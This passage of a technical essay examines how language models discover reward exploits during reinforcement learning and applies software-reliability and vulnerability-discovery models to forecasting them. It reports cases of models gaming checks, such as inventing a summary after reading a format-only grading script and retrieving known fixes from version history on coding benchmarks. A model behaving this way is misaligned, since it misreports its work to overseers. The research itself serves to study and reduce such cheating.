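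GRPO explains this pattern. If all responses to a prompt earn the same visible reward, whether zero or full marks, only the hidden word distinguishes their scores. On a task of medium difficulty, the visible rewards differ too, so training has something else to reinforce. A repair can therefore backfire by making the visible task harder. This happened when Prime Intellect forbade the letter "v", which "silver" contains, and the model adopted the word even faster.

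### What changes the odds of trying an exploit

Developers want a policy to explore so that it can discover good solutions to hard tasks, but the settings that encourage exploration also help it find exploits. One of these settings is *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. A word that is a million times less likely than the most likely one at a temperature of 1 is only 100,000 times less likely at 1.2. Xiaomi monitored how varied its policy's choices were and adjusted the training when they became too uniform, which also keeps rare behavior from disappearing.

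The number of attempts per task also affects whether a policy finds an exploit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) discusses BroRL, a method that raises this number from 16 to 512 so that fewer groups of attempts consist entirely of failures or successes. If the policy cheats on a task once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a cheat 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 about 40% of the time. *SimHack* also found that cheating began earlier with more attempts per problem.

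Hints in the prompt can also affect how soon a model finds an exploit. Prime Intellect told the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colors, without mentioning the hidden word. Use of "silver" then began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. A 3B model showed the same effect, at step 53 instead of 66. The company suspects that naming the topic made related words more likely and that such small models handle "do not" poorly. Larger models seem to respond better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

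A policy that can see how the verifier works needs less guesswork to find an exploit. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, the file meant to contain an article to summarize was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

Finally, a policy can bring exploits from other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on models they had first fine-tuned on data that included examples of cheating. These models still almost never cheated at the start, but the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B never learned the exploit, even after the same fine-tuning. Policies with near-zero cheating rates before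 reinforcement learning can therefore differ greatly in what they soon learn.

*Coding or Cheating?* suggests that this kind of transfer also happens in commercial models. It tested models on 20 tasks from three large software projects, with future versions removed from the repositories and network access blocked. Nearly every model still tried to find the official fix, first in the version history and then, if that failed, in deleted data or elsewhere on the disk. Attempts were most common on the hardest tasks, and no model made one when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice. The paper argues that models learned this habit in training environments that did leak the answer. If so, a policy needs to find an exploit mechanism by luck only once before trying it deliberately in many other environments.

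### Ability and inclination

A low p can mean that a model cannot find an exploit, or that it could but rarely looks. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, distinguishes the two cases. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had a verifier with the corresponding flaw, and a secure verifier checked whether a solution was genuine. Some exploits required only a particular comment in the code, while others involved altering the data the verifier used to compute the expected answers. The problem descriptions contained disguised hints.

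The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the unseen ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. With a few exceptions, fine-tuning made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request.

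This may explain why EleutherAI had trouble producing reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The group tried many variations with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The environments had plenty of flaws, and the models could find some of them, but few were reachable in ordinary training at a scale the group could afford.

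### Newer models in old environments

Greater ability can bring exploits within reach abruptly. Suppose an exploit takes nine consecutive actions, and the policy takes each correct action with a probability of 10%. The probability p of completing the exploit in one attempt is then one in a billion. With Xiaomi's batch size, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 training steps is 0.25%. If a better model takes each correct action with a probability of 20%, p rises to about one in two million, and the chance of finding the exploit in 100 steps rises to 72%.

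Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents in simulated control tasks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The change was sometimes abrupt at a certain level of capability. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* similarly predicts that the rate of difficult exploits will jump when language models become able to carry them out. It does not predict what happens as capability increases further.

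The best recent evidence comes from running different models on the same benchmark. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis by the coding company Cursor, compared scores on SWE-bench Pro before and after blocking access to the version history and most of the internet. Scores fell by less than one percentage point for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, and by 20.7 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. These drops measure reward hacking only indirectly, because restricting internet access can also hinder honest work, but an audit of individual attempts found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions before the restrictions had retrieved the known fix.

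The leaks were there for both versions of Opus. Opus 4.6 could probably have used them, since downloading a web page or searching a version history takes only basic commands. The newer model was probably more inclined to look, or better at recognizing that someone had already fixed the bug. The trend also isn't universal. On a related benchmark, restrictions lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 3.8 points and that of the newer GPT-5.5 by 3.4 at the same effort setting.

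*Coding or Cheating?* found almost no cheating by Opus 4.8. In three attempts at each of the 20 tasks, its only suspicious action was to inspect installed packages, which was reasonable for that task. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and tools, and Jain notes that telling models not to stop working increased attempts to cheat. The number of exploits a model reaches therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its generation.

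Training can also increase a model's tendency to cheat without making exploits any easier. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Cheating rose by between 32% and 170% on tasks designed so that the exploits required little skill. Part of the increase came from ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

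### Is the reachable set all that matters?

For a developer with one model and a fixed training budget, a flaw that the policy will almost certainly never exploit does no harm. An environment could contain many such flaws and still be safe to train on. There is also evidence that models concentrate on a fairly small share of the available exploits. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models attempted 38 tasks without any encouragement to cheat. Every model cheated on at least three tasks, but the cheating rate was 30.5% on tasks that involved a research pipeline and 2.9% on the others. The tasks they exploited most often resembled familiar ways of cheating in science. Blocking a few well-known ways of cheating could therefore prevent much of the cheating that a current model would learn.

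Developers reuse environments with later models, which may be able to reach exploits that earlier models couldn't. In Jain's comparison, a leak that made almost no difference to one model's score inflated its successor's by 14 points. A developer who fixes only the flaws the current model can reach therefore leaves the rest for the next one. This doesn't show that the supply of exploits is infinite. In a frozen environment, the set of reachable exploits can grow with each generation of models, but only until it includes every exploit that already exists.

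Greater capability can also reduce cheating, because a better model solves more tasks honestly. Prime Intellect's results suggest that exploits spread more slowly when the model can still improve through honest work. But developers tend to replace easy tasks with harder ones, as Shen and colleagues did in SETA, and this undoes the advantage by keeping the model on tasks it rarely solves honestly.

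Developers can find exploits before the policy does by searching for them, as Xiaomi did with its hack agent. When asked to look for exploits, EleutherAI's Qwen model found about seven times as many as it used unprompted. An attacker about as capable as the policy can thus expose flaws that the policy would take a long time to reach. But even when asked, EleutherAI's models missed about 65% of the unseen exploits, all of which the researchers knew existed.

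## Models of how faults are found, with and without a finite total

Engineers have modeled the discovery of software faults since the early 1970s (Lyu, *Software Reliability Theory*, 2002). Their *software reliability growth models* use a record of when testers found each fault to forecast how many more they will find, usually assuming that programmers fixed each one immediately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the same methods can apply to agents that use tools, once such records have been collected. Applying them to reward exploits would mean counting each exploit mechanism as a fault.

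Some of these models have a finite total and others don't. A developer can rarely determine whether the supply of exploits is finite by checking which kind fits better, because the two kinds can agree closely over the whole period the records cover and differ only afterwards.

The amount of searching so far is t, given in the examples as weeks of constant effort. The expected number of distinct faults found by then is m(t). The discovery rate is the slope of m(t), the expected number of new faults per week.

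### Equally easy faults

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 is one of the oldest. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, lists its assumptions. The program starts with a fixed number of faults, N. Testers find each one independently and at the same constant rate, b, and each repair is immediate and adds no new fault. After i repairs, the discovery rate is therefore

b × (N − i).

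If there are N = 100 faults and testers find each one at a rate of b = 0.05 per week, they find an average of five faults a week at first and 2.5 a week once half are gone. After the other 99 are found, the last fault takes another 20 weeks on average. Finding all 100 takes about 104 weeks.

A fault escapes discovery until time t with probability e^(−bt), so the expected number found is N(1 − e^(−bt)).

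The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 has the same curve but treats the total as random, with an expected value of a. It starts from the assumption that the discovery rate is proportional to the expected number of faults left:

dm/dt = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0.

The number left, a − m, then shrinks at a rate of b times itself, as in radioactive decay. It equals a·e^(−bt), which gives

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

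The curve levels off at a. With b = 0.05, half of the remaining faults disappear about every 14 weeks. *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) shows that a single debugging run cannot distinguish this model from Jelinski–Moranda, but both have a finite total.

### A curve that slows but never stops

In the Goel–Okumoto model, each discovery lowers the rate by the same amount, b. In the Musa–Okumoto model, each discovery lowers it by the same percentage. If λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ determines how much each discovery lowers it, then

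dm/dt = λ₀e^(−θm).

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, attribute the difference between the models to whether all faults are equally likely to cause failures. If some faults cause failures much more often than others, testers tend to find those first, and later repairs lower the failure rate less.

Multiplying both sides by e^(θm) and integrating gives e^(θm) − 1 = λ₀θt, so

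m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt).

The discovery rate is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt). It keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the total number of faults found grows without limit.

The table compares a Goel–Okumoto curve (a = 100, b = 0.05) with a Musa–Okumoto curve (λ₀ = 5, θ = 0.0135).

| Weeks of searching | Faults found, Goel–Okumoto | Faults found, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 38 |
| 20 | 63 | 63 |
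| 40 | 86 | 97 |
| 100 | 99 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 313 |

During the first 20 weeks, the two models' curves never differ by more than about 1.2 faults. Chance would typically move a count of 63 up or down by about eight, so no test on those 20 weeks could show which curve was right. By week 100, the first model predicts a new fault about every 30 weeks, and the second predicts about two every three weeks.

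*Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) gives a similar example with simulated data. The discoveries came from a process with a constant rate, so there was no depletion. Up to t = 100, a Musa–Okumoto curve fitted them about as well as the correct straight line. Over the next 100 units of time, the straight line predicts 50 more faults and the curve about 27.

The shape of a fitted curve can also mislead. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a model to 14 days of failures in an IBM program. The fitted curve steepened throughout that period. When Huynh extended the same curve to 21 days without adding data, it began to flatten at about day 14.6. The bend came entirely from the chosen formula, but a developer who saw only the longer plot might take it as evidence that the faults were running out.

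Many reliability models have been proposed, but Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) concludes that there isn't enough data to say that any of them consistently predicts better than the others.

### Why a finite stock can look endless

A good fit to the Musa–Okumoto curve would not show that the supply is infinite, either. Lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020) call the label "infinite-faults model" misleading, because in practice the curve stays below the number of faults the program started with.

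Miller's 1985 report explains how finite and infinite models are related. Give each fault its own discovery rate, b₁, b₂ and so on. The expected number found is then the sum of 1 − e^(−bᵢt) over all faults, and the shape of the curve depends on how the rates are spread. Equal rates give the Jelinski–Moranda model. In Littlewood's model, the rates vary according to a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter α and a scale parameter β, and the discovery rate is

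Nαβ / (1 + βt)^(α+1).

The faults are about equally easy to find when α is large, but when it is small, a few are easy and most are very hard, and the rate of discovery then falls almost as slowly as 1/t. As α approaches zero, Littlewood's curve becomes the Musa–Okumoto curve.

Suppose a program has 120 faults in six groups of 20. On average, testers take one week to find each fault in the first group, ten weeks for each in the second, and so on up to 100,000 weeks for each in the sixth. They find about 35 faults in the first 10 weeks, 55 in 100 weeks, 75 in 1,000 weeks and 95 in 10,000 weeks. Each tenfold increase in search time yields another 20, just as it would if the groups went on forever. The faults do eventually run out, but each of the hardest ones takes about 1,900 years to find on average.

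This program also shows that many faults can remain even when testers rarely find new ones. After 1,000 weeks, testers find a new fault only about once every two years, yet 45 of the 120 faults are still there.

The discovery rate in such a program is roughly k/t, where k is a constant. At time t, testers have already found most faults with rates well above 1/t, and those with rates well below 1/t rarely turn up. Most new discoveries therefore come from faults with rates near 1/t. If every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults, the number with rates near 1/t stays about the same as t grows, and each adds about 1/t to the discovery rate. The exact calculation gives k/t when each tenfold range contains 2.3k faults.

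Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that large software systems generally behave this way. They cite Adams's study of IBM mainframe operating systems, in which the chance that a test fails fell as k/t, much more slowly than the exponential decline expected for a single bug. Adams's data fit the even spread only roughly. Among the bugs that caused failures most often, the number of bugs increased with rarity faster than an even spread would predict, and the increase came close to that prediction only among rarer bugs. The argument also holds only if rates vary widely, since 100 faults that were equally easy to find would still follow the Goel–Okumoto curve.

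A finite stock does limit how slowly the discovery rate can fall. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start with a single fault whose discovery rate is b. It survives until time t with probability e^(−bt), so it contributes b·e^(−bt) to the expected discovery rate at that time. This is largest when b = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected discovery rate of at most

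N / (et),

however the individual rates are spread. For 100 faults, the limit is 0.37 discoveries a week after 100 weeks. The Musa–Okumoto curve in the table still has a rate of 0.65 at that point, so a finite stock would need at least 175 faults to produce it. A persistent rate thus gives a minimum for the original stock but no maximum.

The bound assumes the worst case at every moment. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the fault rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the actual failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. They later proposed a tighter bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, citing earlier research that suggested fault rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

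Under the 1/t pattern, an audit much smaller than the training run will probably miss some mechanisms. Suppose auditors repair everything they find in 25,000 attempts, about one step of Xiaomi's run, and training then continues to 2.5 million attempts. If the policy searches as the auditors did, it should find about k × ln(100), or 4.6k, further mechanisms. Even if k is only 1, or about 2.3 mechanisms per tenfold increase in attempts, the policy should find four or five more.

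An infinite stock of faults can cause less trouble than a large finite one. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes infinitely many faults, each rarer than the last by a constant factor. If the faults have discovery rates of 1 per week, 1/2 per week, 1/4 per week and so on, testers find only about 11 of them in the first 1,000 weeks. The distribution of discovery rates across faults therefore matters more to a developer than whether the stock is finite.

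### Repairs that add faults

The finite models above assume that every repair works and has no side effects. Models of *imperfect debugging* drop that assumption. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) uses two probabilities, p that a repair removes the fault and r that it introduces another. The model can also cover repairs that introduce several faults if r is the average number added. After m discoveries, the expected number of faults left is a − pm + rm. If all faults are equally easy to find, the Goel–Okumoto equation becomes

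dm/dt = b[a − (p − r)m],

and its solution is

m(t) = [a/(p − r)] × (1 − e^(−b(p − r)t)).

Here m also counts rediscoveries of faults that an earlier repair failed to remove.

If p is greater than r, each repair removes more faults than it adds on average, and the total converges to a/(p − r). If p equals r, discoveries continue at the original rate of ab forever. If p is less than r, discoveries accelerate.

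When every repair removes its target (p = 1), the condition is that each repair adds fewer than one new fault on average. Repairing the original 100 faults adds 100r new ones, repairing those adds 100r² more, and so on, for a total of 100/(1 − r). That is 125 if one repair in five adds a fault, 200 if half do and 1,000 if nine in ten do. The added faults also slow the process. With b = 0.05, the number of faults left halves every 14 weeks if repairs add no faults, but only every 139 weeks if r = 0.9.

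Brady and colleagues mention a variant in which 100 discoveries lead to a net removal of only 85 bugs. That multiplies the eventual total by about 1.18, which would hardly change a developer's plans. But the figure comes from ordinary software, and repairs to verifiers may well be less reliable. For a fixed environment, r is therefore more useful to measure than the discovery rate alone, because it determines whether repeated repair can eliminate the faults.

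The condition depends on how many faults there are, not on how hard they are to find. Suppose each patch leaves exactly one new fault, so the supply is endless, but each new fault takes twice as long to find, on average, as the one before. If the first takes 20 weeks on average, the next four take 40, 80, 160 and 320, and finding all five takes 620 weeks. If each new fault were as easy to find as the first, finding five would take 100 weeks. A developer whose faults became harder to find at this rate could reasonably treat the problem as solved after a few patches, even though the supply is infinite.

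Bishop and Bloomfield argue that faulty repairs have little effect on their bound in the long run. A fault introduced at time c contributes at most 1/(e(t − c)), which is close to the usual 1/(et) once t is much larger than c. In one experiment they analyzed, with 31 known faults, a repair introduced a fault that caused a failure much earlier than the bound predicted, but this had little effect on later reliability. The argument works for occasional bad repairs but fails if repairs keep adding easy faults, because some faults are then always recent.

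New faults can also arrive whether or not anyone repairs anything. In one of Yamada's models, given in *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020), the total number of faults ever present is a(1 + αt), where α is the growth rate (unrelated to Littlewood's α). The expected number found is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))(1 − α/b) + αat.

If a = 100, b = 0.05 and α = 0.01, one new fault arrives each week. The discovery rate falls from five a week and levels off near one, with about 20 faults still undiscovered. Malaiya (2020), in *Quantitative Security*, describes the same balance between arrival and discovery for security flaws in software that changes steadily.

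Every fault in this model is eventually found, after 20 weeks on average, but the program is never free of faults. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, makes the same distinction. When the range of possible attacks keeps growing, a defender may eventually block each attack without ever having blocked all of them at once. The same could be true of a training distribution that keeps gaining environments, even if every repair were perfect.

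### Forecasting the exploits of a policy in training

Reward exploits violate several of the assumptions behind these models. The resulting errors can make a forecast of future discoveries too high or too low, and they may not cancel out.

#### Search effort

Suppose 100 equally easy mechanisms exist and a developer initially discovers five a week. If the developer has doubled its weekly attempts by the time half the mechanisms are gone, it will again discover five a week. A model fitted to calendar time would show no depletion and forecast too many future discoveries. If the developer had instead halved its weekly attempts, discoveries would have dropped to 1.25 a week, and the forecast would be too low.

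The usual remedy is to measure t by how much the software has run. Musa and Ackerman use processor time, since software can fail only when it runs. Tandem Computers (1996) also found processor time the best measure of testing, while calendar time and the number of test cases gave no credible results. This is a reason not to simply count rollouts, which resemble test cases and can differ greatly in length. Tokens generated might be a better measure, though they don't measure how hard the policy is looking for exploits.

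The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* shows how many times each month human drivers had to take over from self-driving cars in California. Dividing these counts by the miles driven changed the trend as well as the level.

#### Independent discovery

The models assume that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. But a policy that has learned one reliable exploit has little reason to try others, so an easy exploit can hide the rest until someone patches it. Ohba's model, which appears in *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013), covers a similar case, in which testers cannot detect some faults until others are gone:

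m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + [(1 − c)/c]·e^(−bt)).

Here c can be read as the share of faults that testers can detect at the start, and c = 1 gives the Goel–Okumoto model. With a = 100, b = 0.05 and c = 0.1, testers find only 0.5 faults a week at first, as if there were 10 in all. The rate then rises to 1.4 a week by week 44, even though the number of undiscovered faults keeps falling. A forecast based on the early weeks would be much too low.

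Discoveries can also come in clusters, because a policy that has faked one installed package may soon try faking other things. A forecast made during a cluster will tend to be too high, while one made just after it may be too low. The later forecast may be too low because discoveries decline once the policy has used up one family of exploits, which looks like depletion of the whole stock.

One repair can remove several undiscovered flaws. A developer who moves the verifier out of the policy's reach may close many mechanisms at once, and a forecast of remaining flaws based on earlier patches would then be too high. Ordinary bugs can also interact. Miller's 1985 report mentions a NASA experiment in which a program with two bugs failed more often than the two bugs did separately, so repairing one would have lowered the failure rate by more than that bug caused on its own.

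#### A searcher that learns

Growth models treat each fault's discovery rate as fixed, but training keeps changing the policy that searches for faults. Suppose the policy in the Goel–Okumoto example has found 63 of 100 mechanisms by week 20, and its discovery rate has fallen to 1.8 a week. If an improved policy can also reach 100 further mechanisms, each as easily as the old ones, the rate rises to 6.8 a week. The earlier forecast of 37 remaining discoveries was correct for the old policy but is 100 too low for the new one.

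Software testers also improve with practice. The *delayed S-shaped* model of Yamada, Ohba and Osaki represents this with

m(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)].

With a = 100 and b = 0.1, the discovery rate rises until week 10, when testers have found 26 faults, and then falls. A finite model without learning can be badly wrong when fitted to data from the period when the rate is rising. Spreij shows in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* that the standard estimate of N in the Jelinski–Moranda model can be infinite. Such an estimate reflects how little information the data contain about the total, so it isn't evidence of an endless supply. Learning can therefore make a forecast too high while the searcher is still improving, and too low if the data come from before the improvement.

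Training can also narrow the search, because the policy repeats whatever earned reward and tries fewer alternatives. New discoveries then decline even though the flaws are still there, and the forecast is too low for any searcher with different habits. Brady and colleagues report a similar effect among human testers. A debugging team soon finds little, but another tester who takes over the software often finds several important bugs quickly.

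Changing the tasks has much the same effect as changing the tester. In telephone exchanges that Bishop and Bloomfield studied, failures sometimes became more frequent after years of use, apparently because newly installed exchanges used the software differently. Similarly, a forecast of exploits based on one set of training tasks will be too low if later tasks exercise parts of the verifier that the earlier ones rarely touched.

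#### Exploits that nobody notices

Programmers usually notice ordinary software faults because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer. A successful exploit produces a passing grade, so the log of discoveries contains only the cheating that an auditor recognized. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a milder version of this problem, in which programmers can diagnose a fault only after it has caused d failures. Their bound then becomes d times as large. If auditors recognize an exploit only on its tenth use, the guaranteed limit on the rate of successful cheating is ten times higher than with immediate repair. A mechanism that auditors never recognize doesn't enter the log, so the forecast leaves it out however often the policy uses it.

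## Whether security vulnerabilities run out

Security researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply. Their records go back much further than records of reward exploits. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program. Like an exploit mechanism, it can stay in the code for years without causing a visible failure, so people usually find it only by looking for it. The early studies reached opposite conclusions, partly because some followed a fixed body of code and others projects that kept changing. In 2026, AI models found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, some of them 15 to 20 years old, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, argued that an end to the supply was in sight.

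### A discovery rate that might be constant

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether finding vulnerabilities made software measurably better. He used data from ICAT, the predecessor of the US National Vulnerability Database, and analyzed each release of a program separately. He assumed that a release ships with a fixed number of vulnerabilities and that patches remove some without adding any. He fitted reliability growth models to the discovery dates because a slowdown in discoveries would let him estimate a finite total.

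Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of vulnerability discovery stays constant for long periods. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) summarizes his results by system. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0 showed no convincing decline. Red Hat 6.2 did show one, but Rescorla noted other possible explanations. He had chosen his assumptions, where he could, to favor the view that finding vulnerabilities is useful, which makes the result more striking.

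In March 2004, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote on the blog Freedom to Tinker that the supply of security bugs seemed "practically inexhaustible". If so, he argued, patching could not make a released product any safer.

But failing to rule out a constant rate doesn't show that the rate is constant, and a constant rate doesn't require an infinite supply. Felten's rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of code, or 10,000 bugs in a product of 30 million lines. Rescorla mentions that Internet Explorer 5.5 had 39 published vulnerabilities in 2002. If researchers find 40 a year out of 10,000 equally obscure bugs, the rate falls to about 38 a year after a decade. Nobody could detect that decline, because chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 40 up or down by about six. Felten's word "practically" therefore matters, because his conclusion could be right for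 anyone deciding whether to patch a product during its lifetime, even though the product has a finite number of bugs.

### OpenBSD with the code held fixed

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD, a free operating system where depletion seemed more likely because its developers had long made security a priority. The developers also kept a public history of every change to the source code. The researchers combined OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases and found 140 vulnerabilities reported from May 1998 to November 2005. They then searched the source history by hand to learn which of the 15 versions had introduced each flaw and when someone first tried to repair it.

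This let them separate old code from new. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, where the study starts. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied, 14 releases later, were unchanged from version 2.3. Adding up their counts in groups of five versions, or about 2.5 years each, gives the following totals.

| Versions in which the flaws came to light | Flaws already in version 2.3 | Flaws introduced later | Total |
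|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.7 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 | 18 | 33 |

The total number of vulnerabilities discovered did not fall during the first five years, because discoveries in newer code offset the decline in the original code. By the last period, the total had fallen by 35%, and discoveries in the original code had fallen by 62%. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence for the decline in the original code. Rescorla had also meant to follow individual releases, but he depended on ICAT's data, and the limitations of that data were one reason for Ozment and Schechter's study.

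The decline was slow. Half of the 87 old flaws took more than about 2.6 years to find, and the true median is probably longer because the calculation excludes flaws that nobody had found by 2005.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so the reports might have declined because researchers lost interest. In the last five versions, however, the original code made up about 63% of the lines but only 45% of the newly reported flaws, so newer code yielded about twice as many flaws per line. A general loss of interest in OpenBSD would not explain this difference, because it would have affected old and new code alike, but researchers may have preferred to look at recent changes.

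The researchers also counted closely related flaws as one if people found them within a few days of each other, which resembles counting exploits by mechanism. They often had to count a bundle of third-party fixes as a single vulnerability, and they warn that this could make depletion look faster than it was.

### Projects that keep growing

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested the economic prediction that as vulnerabilities become fewer and harder to find, money spent on security should bring diminishing returns and developers should make fewer fixes per day. They matched 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's products, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, another Apache server, with the code changes that fixed them. They then averaged the number of fixes over a moving one-year window.

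Mozilla's developers were moving their work to a new repository, so the records showed a sharp drop in changes of every kind, including vulnerability fixes, which fell from about 1.4 a day to under 0.1. The fix rate for the Apache web server had been roughly constant since 2007, and Tomcat's was rising. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that the supply of easily fixable vulnerabilities was not yet running out.

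This doesn't contradict the OpenBSD result, because the count covered whole projects, including the code their developers kept adding. Mozilla's later browsers, for example, inherited almost none of Firefox 2's code, so fixing Firefox 2 could do little to reduce the flaws in them. A developer who logs exploits across an entire training distribution would face the same problem, because the log could show a steady rate even if the older environments had almost no flaws left. To separate old flaws from new ones, the developer would need to record when each was introduced.

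In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (2022), Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox between 2011 and 2020. They dated each vulnerability automatically by tracing the lines its patch changed back to the release that introduced them. When those lines came from several releases, they calculated results for both the earliest and the latest. Both programs became more secure with time, and the number of vulnerabilities remaining in them declined, but newer code was not necessarily safer. Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD.

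A count of remaining vulnerabilities can include only those that someone eventually finds. In 2026, Mozilla fixed a 20-year-old bug in the part of Firefox that handles XSLT, a language for transforming web documents. The bug must have been in every version of Firefox that Shi and colleagues studied, but it is missing from their totals because their data end in 2020. Such data also understate the number of flaws in recent releases, because researchers have had less time to find them.

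### How often repairs fail

Repairs could also sustain the supply of vulnerabilities if they regularly left flaws behind or added new ones. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes left the vulnerability partly open, and nearly 5% harmed the software. A third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years before anyone fixed them.

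These failure rates are much too low to make the supply endless. In the model of imperfect repair described earlier, if 93% of repairs work and 5% add a new vulnerability, the eventual number of discoveries is only about 14% higher than with perfect repairs. If both kinds of failure were three times as common, it would be about 56% higher. The 5% may be too high, because some of the harm was presumably ordinary malfunction rather than new vulnerabilities. Both failure rates may also be too low, since they include only the failures that someone noticed.

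In ordinary software, new vulnerabilities probably come mainly from new features and other changes, and only rarely from security patches. Patches to verifiers could introduce new exploits more often. A security patch usually restores a rule the programmer meant to enforce, such as a limit on how much data a function may read, but a verifier's author may have no exact rule for what counts as doing the task.

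### Firefox in early 2026

Until 2026, automated searches for flaws mostly used *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and detect crashes. Finding other flaws was slow because an expert had to read the source code, but language models changed this within a few months.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox during a two-week collaboration with Mozilla. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the scan covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, so most of the reports were not of confirmed vulnerabilities.

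Mozilla then built its own *harness*, a program that lets a model run code and test suspected bugs. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each searching a particular file. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, the search found 271 more security bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

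Willison, a software developer and blogger, transcribed Mozilla's monthly totals of security bugs fixed, which cover bugs from all sources. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 in every month of 2025, and 25 in January 2026. The count rose to 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, slightly more than the 420 fixed in the previous 15 months combined. Besides the 271 bugs, April's total includes 41 that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found internally, about a third of them with fuzzing and other older techniques.

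Mozilla credits the increase from 22 to 271 to its improved harness as well as better models, and the second search may also have been much larger, so the increase doesn't mean that the newer model was 12 times as good at finding flaws. Opus 4.6 itself found an "impressive amount" of further vulnerabilities when Mozilla first ran it in the new harness.

Some of the flaws had survived many years of searching. One was 15 years old and was in the code for an element that labels groups of form fields. Fuzzers had missed another for years, though a tiny test page could trigger it by giving a table more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number. A third was in code that both Mozilla and outsiders had fuzzed extensively.

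Mozilla fixed about 21 security bugs a month in 2025, with no clear trend that would have predicted the later surge. At that pace, the 423 fixes of April would have taken about 20 months. The steady rate reflected how fast the existing searchers worked, and it could have been the same whether a few hundred flaws remained or many thousands.

### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

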